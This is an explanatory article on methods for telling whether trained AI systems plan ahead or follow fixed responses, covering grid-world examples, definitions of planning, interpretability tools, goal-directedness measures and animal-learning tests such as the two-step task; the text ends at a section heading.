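# How to Tell Whether a Trained AI System Follows Fixed Responses or Plans Ahead

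## What separates a fixed policy from a planning agent

An AI system that has learned to act, whether it plays a game, steers a robot or writes text, has a policy, meaning any rule that turns its observations into actions. A fixed stimulus-response policy relies on learned associations and doesn't work out what an action would lead to. A planning agent forms possible courses of action when it has to decide, predicts their consequences and compares them. The two are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same actions as long as conditions resemble those of training. The problem belongs partly to reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error on a numerical reward, and partly to interpretability, which studies what goes on inside trained networks.

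A small grid is enough to show the difficulty. It has three rows, A to C, and five columns, with the goal at B5. One system holds a table with an arrow for every other square:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | → | → | → | → | ↓ |
| **B** | → | → | → | → | goal |
| **C** | → | → | → | → | ↑ |

The fixed policy stores an arrow for each square, and at each move it follows the arrow for the square it is on. The planning agent instead has a map of which squares adjoin which and where the goal is. At each move it lists the squares it could reach in one step, then in two, and so on until the list includes the goal. It then takes the first step of the shortest route, breaking ties in favor of a route that starts to the right. From B1, both systems reach the goal by moving right four times. They also make the same moves from every other square, because each arrow matches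 the step that the search would choose. An observer therefore couldn't tell which system was which from a record of their moves on this grid, however long it was.

If a wall is added on B4, the table still has an arrow pointing right at B3, so the system that uses it walks from B1 to B3 and keeps pushing against the wall forever. The searching system, once its map includes the wall, finds a six-step route that leaves the middle row at B3 and returns to it at the far end. The difference is easy to miss because the two systems still make the same move on 12 of the 13 open squares other than the goal. A test that started from A2, for example, would not reveal it. A searching system with an outdated map would also get stuck at B3, so failure on such a test may come from wrong information rather than from how the system chooses its moves.

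### One mapping, many ways to compute it

An engineer could repair the table by making its entries depend on the layout of the walls as well as the square. If the table covered every layout, it would choose the same moves as the searching system. Every policy, including a planner's, is a mapping from inputs to actions, and a table can represent any finite mapping. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function from the agent program. The agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and an observer could in principle tabulate it from outside by trying inputs. The agent program runs inside the agent and produces those actions. A fixed policy and a planner can have the same function but different programs. An investigator therefore needs to find out how the system computes its mapping and how far beyond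 the trained cases the mapping still works well.

In any large domain, the full table would be too big to store or to fill in from experience. With the start and the goal fixed, the remaining 13 squares of the small grid allow 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, arrangements of walls. An eight-by-eight grid allows 2<sup>62</sup>, more than four billion billion. *Intelligent Agents* puts the table for chess at 10<sup>150</sup> entries or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

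A chess network that does well on unfamiliar positions is doing something other than recall. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested a network on 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position in the training data. The network solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles.

Such a network may still not plan, because a program can be vastly smaller than its table without ever considering the future. Russell and Norvig's own comparison is with the five-line calculator routine that replaced printed tables of square roots. The serious alternative to planning is a collection of heuristics, learned rules of thumb that each use features of the present situation to pick a good action, such as "If the car in front brakes, brake." On the grid, a system might follow this rule: move right if the next square is free; if it isn't, move up,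 or down when already in the top row; in the last column, turn towards the goal. The rule involves no prediction, yet it gets the system past any single wall, including one on B4. It takes walls on both A4 and B4 to defeat it. The system then moves back and forth between B3 and A3 forever, while the searching system goes round by the bottom row. So a test that exposes a table may fail to expose a decent heuristic, and the investigator has to guess which heuristics are plausible before choosing the test.

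The female sphex wasp is a well-known example of behaviour that looks like foresight but follows a fixed routine. She drags a paralysed caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times if the entomologist keeps moving it.

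### Three conditions for planning

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning have usually required an explicit world model. A world model is anything inside a system, or recoverable from it, that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. MuZero, a game-playing system, has one as a separate component and runs a search procedure over it, so nobody doubts that it plans. The requirement is less helpful for a network that has no such component by design. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, faced this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and proposed a looser standard. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they count a system as planning if it meets three conditions:

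1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

The searching system on the grid meets all three conditions. It forms routes, measures each by whether and how soon it reaches the goal, and takes the first step of the best one. The table meets none, because it never combines its arrows into a route, although an observer could trace them from B1 to the goal and call the result a plan. Systems that meet only some of the conditions are more instructive. The wasp has something like a sequence of steps that governs her behaviour, but nothing suggests that she checks it against a prediction of how it will turn out. A network might also carry information about its next few moves as a by-product of other computation. If that information has no effect on the move it makes, the network fails the third condition, however accurate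 the information is.

Bush and colleagues point out that their standard is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists speak of choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The only important difference is that the system may predict consequences by any method. This seems right for trained networks, which may not be organised as an engineer would design them, but it makes "predicts consequences" the vaguest part of the definition, and most disagreements about particular networks are about whether they meet that condition. The standard covers only planning at decision time, so a system that used a simulator during training but afterwards just reacts does not qualify.

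### Look-ahead, planning and search

Look-ahead is a weaker condition than planning because it doesn't require weighing alternatives. A system looks ahead if it uses information about future actions or states to choose its present action. For example, a network at B3 of the walled grid looks ahead if it computes that it will be on A4 two moves from now and moves up because of that, even if it never considered the bottom row.

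Search is a stronger requirement than planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses "search" only for a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A system that builds a single route, finds that the route runs into a wall and repairs it is planning but not searching in this sense. Taufeeque and colleagues drew this distinction because they found a plan that drives their network's moves, but very little sign of competing plans with values attached.

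*Searching for Searching for Search* questions whether "search" is a useful thing to look for. The essay tries to define it broadly enough to cover methods as different as random generation with pruning, gradient descent (which keeps adjusting one candidate) and binary search (which starts with all the options and repeatedly discards half), but concedes that the resulting definition is too broad to guide anyone examining a network. A network also has a limited number of computing steps in one pass from input to output, so it can only approximate an open-ended search, and the approximation will itself consist of heuristics. The essay suggests looking instead for component steps, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. This fits well with the three conditions, which also concern parts and what they do, and which a network could satisfy without running any named algorithm.

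### Training method and decision method

Model-free training is reinforcement learning that gives the system no explicit world model and no planning procedure. Model-based training supplies at least a model. These labels describe how engineers built and trained a system, but they don't establish whether it reacts or plans. Bush and colleagues conclude that their Sokoban network plans, even though its training was model-free. Conversely, a network trained on examples from a planner can respond immediately, without planning.

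### Cases in between

That second arrangement, called amortised planning, means training a network to output directly the answers that a planning procedure would have reached. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through future moves, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million human games, with 50 milliseconds for each estimate. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to reproduce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program uses the network to estimate the value Q(s, a) of every legal move a in the position s and picks the move with the highest value. It never generates later positions. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human players online.

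The program seems to meet part of the definition of planning, because it compares actions by predicting how the game will end, but it doesn't form sequences of moves. A variant that outputs a move directly doesn't make even that comparison. Play alone can't show whether the network plans within a single pass. The program also copies Stockfish imperfectly. At the setting that supplied the training data, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the same puzzles and rated about 400 points higher in a tournament among the programs. A gap like this may be a sign that the network has learned good approximations to the results of search rather than the search itself, but too small a network or too little training would also leave a gap.

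Another intermediate design stores predictions instead of actions. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, with a predictive representation, which stores precomputed answers to certain questions. Its main example is the successor representation, which stores a number M(s, s′) for each pair of states s and s′. This number is the expected count of future visits to s′ if the system starts at s and keeps following its current policy, with later visits discounted. The value of a state s is the sum, over all s′, of M(s, s′) times the reward at s′.

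On the open grid, with a discount of 0.9 per step, the entries for B1 are 1 for B2, 0.9 for B3, 0.81 for B4 and 0.729 for B5. If the goal at B5 is worth 10, B1 is worth 7.29. If the reward moves to B4, the same entries give 8.1 without new learning, which a table of arrows could not do. A wall on B4 removes this advantage, because the entries still include future visits to B4 and B5, and the system will head for the wall until new experience corrects them. Carvalho and colleagues explain that when a route closes, a model needs only a local change, while cached long-run values need changing in many places. The entries also depend on the policy that produced them, so they are a poor guide to a reward in a corner that policy never visits. A system of this kind would pass some tests for planning and fail others, so running only one would mislead an investigator.

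Some systems plan only some of the time. Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built one in *When to Plan*. At each decision, a controller chooses between a reactive policy, which maps the observed state directly to an action and is reliable only near its training data, and a planner, which works everywhere but takes time. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead takes a further αk. If α were 0.5, making and carrying out a ten-step plan would take 15 units, so planning would be worthwhile only where the reactive policy would need more than 15 to get as far. The reactive policy is a group of networks. The uncertainty in their combined output rises when they disagree, and the controller uses it as a sign that the state is unfamiliar. As Labiosa and Hanna continued training the reactive policy on the planner's solutions, the controller moved towards reacting all the time, and by the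 end of training the system hardly planned at all.

A model can also switch between planning and improvising without anyone designing it to. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examined Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on short programming problems. By the paper's criteria, the model chose some words to lead to a later word it had already planned and improvised others, sometimes switching from one word fragment to the next. Whether a system plans may have no single answer, so a careful report will name the task and the stage of training.

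### Goals without plans

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by turning the heating on when an open window cools the room and off when sunlight warms it. Its behaviour is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, since it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and corrects for disturbances, but it follows a fixed rule that links each temperature reading to a response. *Searching for Searching for Search* uses the thermostat as the standard example of control without search, following the researcher Abram Demski. A determined reader could, as the paper notes, describe the thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down", but the three conditions rule out that description because the thermostat doesn't predict what either option would do to the room.

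Evidence that a system reliably reaches a goal is not yet evidence that it plans. Finding search in a network also may not reveal what goal the system pursues, because according to the essay, most forms of search would probably involve no consistent objective.

### Tools for looking inside

A system's behaviour can narrow down how it decides, but the definitions above concern what happens inside it. Several methods examine this directly by working on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. These methods could be applied, for example, to a network that has learned to walk the grid with walls in varying places.

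- A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from the activations, for instance whether the network will leave the middle row at B3.
- **Activation patching** replaces some activations with those from another input. If activations copied from a run with a wall on B4 make the network turn up at B3 on the open grid, its output depends on what they carry.
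- **Ablation** removes or zeroes a part of the network to see what fails without it.
- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations, such as one that a probe has associated with "up", to push the behaviour that way.

A probe shows only that information is present. As Taufeeque and colleagues note, the network may not use it. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses two terms to make this distinction in language models. "Planning-compatible representations" are those that a probe can detect, while "causally active planning sites" are only those where patching has shown an effect on the output.

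## Scoring recorded behaviour as a reaction rule or as pursuit of a goal

An investigator often starts with only a log of what a system observed and what it did next. That is enough to ask whether a reaction rule or a goal better explains the behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its makeup and the laws of physics, while the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that chooses according to its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this contrast into a calculation. It describes a "device" directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Any system can be described both ways, so the paper calculates which description makes the log more probable, and by how much.

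### Devices against agents

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of devices and give each a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each device assigns a probability to every possible next action, and the product of these probabilities along the log is the likelihood of the log under that device. The weighted average over all devices is M<sub>d</sub>.
2. Choose a set of goals, weight them in the same way, and work out which actions would best serve each one. Assume that an agent with a given goal usually takes one of these actions and sometimes errs. The weighted average of the resulting likelihoods is M<sub>g</sub>.
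3. Give the two mixtures, devices and agents, a prior probability of one half each.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, which gives P(agent | log) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>d</sub> + M<sub>g</sub>).

The likelihood of a log is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report its negative natural logarithm, in nats. The explanation with the lower value is better, and a difference of d nats means odds of e<sup>d</sup> to 1 in its favour.

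They tried the method on a grid in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device here reacts to what lies directly in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its own last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts and about 10<sup>14</sup> possible deterministic rules. In a new context, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the system has made the same move on all n earlier visits to a context, the mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). A 24-step loop that passes through four contexts six times each, always making the same move in a given context, therefore has a negative log-probability of 4 × ln 84, or 17.7 nats. Random guessing would give 24 × ln 4, or 33.3 nats.

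The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the method computes the best moves from every cell. It assumes the system takes a best move with some unknown probability, and averages over all values of that probability. Suppose a system walks T steps to a balloon and takes the only best move every time. The negative log-probability of the log under the mixture is then at most ln 4 + ln(T + 1) nats. The first term accounts for not knowing which of the four balloons was the target, and the second for not knowing the error rate. For 20 steps, this bound is 4.4 nats. Each step at which two moves were equally good adds ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

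Orseau and colleagues scored several paths in this way:

| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Towards one balloon, then another (agents may switch goals) | 64.49 | 30.30 |
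| The same path (agents may not switch goals) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours the agent account by 6.85 nats, which is odds of about 940 to 1, or a posterior probability of 0.999. The circles favour the device account by more than 250 million to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon was nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still favours the agent account by about 98,000 to 1. The balloon was hard to reach, and a rule that depends only on the next cell and the last move explains the route even less well than inefficient pursuit of the balloon does.

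### What the verdict depends on

The path that changes direction halfway has two rows in the table because Orseau and colleagues scored it with two sets of agents. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, much of the path looks like a string of mistakes, and the odds favour the device account by about a trillion to 1. If an agent may change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the odds favour the agent account by about 700 trillion to 1. Allowing for a switch adds only a small penalty when none occurs. On a 100-step path, it would lower the log-likelihood by at most 4.6 nats. The result reversed although the triangle's moves were the same, so a posterior from this method means little without the list of hypotheses used to compute it.

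The wall-following path raises the same issue. Orseau and colleagues admit that it may be tempting to describe the system as wanting to avoid walls, but they find this less tempting when compared with a rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, the comparison in the table did not test wall avoidance as a goal, because the only goals it included were the four balloons.

The posterior can also strongly favour one explanation when both are poor, as the random path shows. Guessing every move at random scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of either explanation. Yet the posterior is 92% for the device, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. An investigator should therefore compare both scores with chance before interpreting the posterior.

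Using a richer set of devices doesn't remove the dependence. Orseau and colleagues consider a mixture of all computable devices, each weighted by 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Some of those programs contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, and "device" no longer means a system that doesn't plan. Penalising devices for computing time as well creates the opposite problem. The agent description isn't penalised for the computation needed to solve its planning problem, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the prior weights of agents to compensate. A small adjustment of this kind could decide whether a thermostat, which they regard as equally easy to describe either way, is classed as an agent or a device.

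### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Instead of choosing between two categories, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a goal helps to predict behaviour. They start with a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of average utility that some policy could reach, they find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in all other respects. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless pursuer of U to a perfect one, with no further assumptions built in. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of an observed policy π is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, less the accuracy of a uniform guess:

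MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( ln π′(action | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U, the sum runs over the decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the observed system's behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The maximum-entropy policies move towards the cheese with probability e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>), where β measures how rational the mouse is. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8. Under this prediction, the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under a coin flip it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG, which is the difference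 between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the system must reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. When they made a policy act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to three, and the score of the best policy for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. Likewise, if many crude rules can solve a task, solving it is weak evidence that a system plans.

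The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs. If researchers leave out the variable a system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low. They also have to run other policies in the same environment to find the maximum-entropy policies, so a log of the system's behaviour is not enough.

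Even a well-chosen variable may leave the goal ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. The mouse's moves fit all these descriptions until someone changes the situation.

### Would the system adapt?

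In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to definitions of an agent that consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Suppose the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has a chance to learn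 this. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.70. Under this definition, the mouse is an agent if it switches to going left, but not if it keeps going right.

The full procedure changes one feature of the world at a time and records whether the system's decision rule changes too. Cutting selected causal links then shows why the rule changed. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its move no longer affects anything and it stops responding at all, it had been responding because of the move's consequences. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right structure under certain assumptions, notably that agents are aware of each change and respond optimally.

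If an engineer reverses a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that, under their definition, the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with its design process is. For the same reason, they classify a reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

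This is a useful warning that apparent purpose may come from training rather than from anything the system computes when it acts. But the definition doesn't separate planners from other systems. The mouse may learn about the change through repeated trials, so an animal that slowly replaces one habit with another also counts as an agent. A frozen network that receives a map as part of its input might plan a new route around a new wall while its mapping from inputs to actions stays the same. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the modeller treats the map as an ordinary observation or as a change in how the world works. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the definition on this point, showing that the procedure finds an agent in one drawing of the mouse example but not in another, although both represent essentially the same causal model.

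### Separating effort from ability

A system may also miss a goal because it lacks the ability, which most scores confuse with a lack of direction. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

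Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. GD is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on the parts of each task. In the tower task, the model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has random noise of about 10%. The researchers first had the model only estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Three further tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disturbances,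 and doing all of this with unknown heights.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement in isolation but did no better than the others at the task that combined choosing with building, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well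 below what its abilities allowed.

These results support treating effort and ability as separate quantities, at least for goals stated in a prompt. They don't show how the models chose their actions. The score assumes that a model understands how the parts of a task fit together. Otherwise, a failure to plan would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many times a model measured a block before it stopped, as a sign of persistence. This count doesn't distinguish deliberate persistence from habit because, as they warn, language models can get stuck repeating an output.

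### From a goal to a plan

None of these scores tests the three conditions for planning, so a system can score as pursuing a goal without meeting them. The Go program AlphaGo combined a search through future moves with a policy network that proposed good ones. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the policy network, playing without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Orseau and colleagues cite this network as a system that strongly invites the intentional stance even though it is entirely reactive. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a good deal. The goal is the better description of what the network achieves, but it doesn't explain how the network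 achieves it. The games don't establish that the network is reactive, either. They show that it played well without a separate search, but its layers might still do some look-ahead in a single pass.

An experimenter chose the grid-world triangle's moves, so the triangle planned nothing. Yet its path to the magenta balloon gives "agent" a posterior probability of 0.999.

A score designed to detect far-sighted behaviour has the same difficulty. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a policy is to occur among near-optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards with how likely it is to occur among policies chosen in a less goal-directed way. If few states carry a reward, a near-optimal policy must reflect consequences many steps away. In random environments with ten states, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish computed optimal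 policies from random ones, and the most useful feature was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. But every policy in this experiment was a fixed table assigning actions to the ten states. The solver had done the looking ahead when it computed the optimal policies, as in amortised planning, so a policy could be classified as optimal without doing any planning itself.

Suppose the goal in the previous section's small grid is to be on B5 four moves after starting from B1. Only one of the 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 possible sequences of moves succeeds, and both the table of arrows and the searching system produce it. Both have a MEG of ln 256, or 5.5, so this log can't distinguish them. If the log instead records six moves with a wall on B4, 6 of the 4,096 possible sequences succeed. The searching system scores ln(4,096/6), or 6.5, while the table, which keeps trying to move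 into the wall, scores about 0.0015. This log rules out the table but not the earlier heuristic of stepping around a blocked square, which takes one of the six successful routes and also scores 6.5.

More data of the same kind won't settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a system's whole policy and tries to split it into a reward and a planner that acts on that reward. They prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. For example, the table of arrows counts as a perfect "planner" if the system maximises its immediate reward, earning 1 for following an arrow and 0 for any other move. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because contrived pairs of planner and reward like this one are among the simplest.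 McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, similarly show that every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial.

A poor goal score also doesn't reliably show that a system isn't planning. A planner may look like a device if its goal is missing from the list of goals tested, as the goal-switching path did when the test only allowed agents that kept one goal.

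Some researchers conclude that there is no objective fact about whether a system pursues a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame that the observer chooses. These arguments are persuasive about the scores in this section, which change with the chosen goals, variables and priors. They are less persuasive about planning, because whether a system predicts the results of its possible actions, and whether those predictions affect its choice, are questions about causes inside the system.

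A passive log can rule out a particular reaction rule, and it can show that assuming a goal is the simpler way to predict a system under the conditions in the log. Predictions for new conditions are less reliable, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable. A log can't establish planning, because a system with the right fixed response to each recorded situation would have produced the same log. To test for planning, the investigator has to choose a specific alternative and create a situation in which a system using it would act differently from one that plans.

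## Changing the rewards or the rules and watching the response

Animal psychologists have long run experiments of this kind. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food, or out of habit because pressing has produced food in that cage before. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that could distinguish these explanations, using a method psychologists call outcome devaluation. They trained rats to perform an action, made its outcome worthless, and then watched whether the rats still performed it when they got no further feedback.

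### Making an outcome worthless

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers:

1. Train the animal to press the left lever for pellets of one flavour and the right lever for pellets of another.
2. In a different place, pair one of the flavours with illness.
3. Bring the animal back to the levers, deliver no pellets whatever it does, and count the presses on each side.

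An animal that expects a particular flavour from each lever will now prefer the lever for the unspoiled flavour, while one that presses out of habit will show no preference, because pressing has never had a bad result on either lever. The test delivers no pellets so that the animal can't learn anything new from pressing. The test needs a second lever because illness might put the animal off food in general, and animals press less once food stops coming. Both effects would reduce pressing on both levers. Animals usually pass the test early in training, but after extensive training they may keep pressing for the spoiled food.

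In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan interpreted these two kinds of behaviour as two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward. A model-based learner learns what each action leads to and uses this to calculate the action's value when it has to choose, which is a form of planning. When the pellets are spoiled, the model-based learner's value for pressing falls at once, while the model-free learner's stored value stays high until further presses lower it. Both terms describe how a learner chooses, whatever method engineers used to train it.

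The test needs adjusting for AI systems because many networks receive no reward signal once training ends. Changing the reward in the simulator would therefore not affect a frozen network's behaviour, even if the network planned. The change has to reach the system through its input or through further training away from the test situation. But a network uses the same weights in many situations, so further training in one may change its behaviour in others even if the network doesn't predict consequences.

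### The two-step task

Devaluation yields only a few informative choices per animal. In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, which can use hundreds of trials to separate the two kinds of control. The subject first chooses left or right. Left leads to state A with probability 0.7 and to state B otherwise, while right leads to B with probability 0.7 and to A otherwise. In either state, the subject makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The reward probabilities drift between 0.25 and 0.75, so the subject has to keep learning.

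A single trial shows how the two kinds of learner differ. Suppose each state offers only one action, all values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves a value halfway to the latest result. The subject chooses left, reaches B by the rare transition, and receives a reward of 1.

A model-free learner that credits its first choice raises the value of left to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The value of right stays at 0.5, so the learner repeats left.

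A model-based learner credits the state where it found the reward. B rises to 0.75 and A stays at 0.5. The learner then combines these values with the transition probabilities:

- left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to right, because right is the more reliable way back to B. The same arithmetic gives the values after each kind of trial that starts with left:

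| Transition and result | Model-free: left, right | Next choice | Model-based: left, right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (A), reward | 0.75, 0.5 | left | 0.675, 0.575 | left |
| Common (A), no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | right | 0.325, 0.425 | right |
| Rare (B), reward | 0.75, 0.5 | left | 0.575, 0.675 | right |
| Rare (B), no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | right | 0.425, 0.325 | left |

The two learners disagree only after rare transitions. Real subjects choose with some randomness, so researchers compare how often a subject repeats its first choice after each of the four kinds of trial. They commonly assume that the probability of choosing an action with value Q is proportional to e<sup>βQ</sup>. With β = 5, the model-free learner repeats left after a rare rewarded trial 78% of the time, and the model-based learner 38%. A reward raises the model-free learner's rate of repeating by the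 same amount after either kind of transition, but it raises the model-based learner's rate only after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one. Researchers call this second pattern a transition–outcome interaction and treat it as the sign of model-based control.

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes the usual model of this mixture, in which the value of each first choice is w times its model-based value plus (1 − w) times its model-free value. On the trial above, right has a higher value than left only when w exceeds 0.71. A subject could therefore rely mostly on planning and still tend to repeat left.

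The amount of reward a subject earns cannot replace this analysis. In Kool and colleagues' simulations of the original task, changing w, the weight given to model-based control, barely changed the reward earned, whatever the learning rate and the randomness of choice. Akam and colleagues' simulated model-free and model-based learners earned a reward on 55.8% and 55.7% of trials, respectively, compared with 50% for random choice.

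### A network trained without a model

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free method to train a small recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next, on many short episodes of a version of this task. In each episode, one second-step state, chosen at random, gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The transition probabilities stayed the same, at 0.75 and 0.25. The network's input included its last action and the last reward. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights, so the network could adapt within an episode only through its activations.

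The network's choices showed the full model-based pattern. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. The result is good evidence that model-free training can produce a network that does more than repeat rewarded actions. It is weaker evidence of planning. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network instead followed a model-free strategy with a suitable representation of the situation, a possibility that Akam and colleagues had described the year before.

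### Fixed rules that pass as planning

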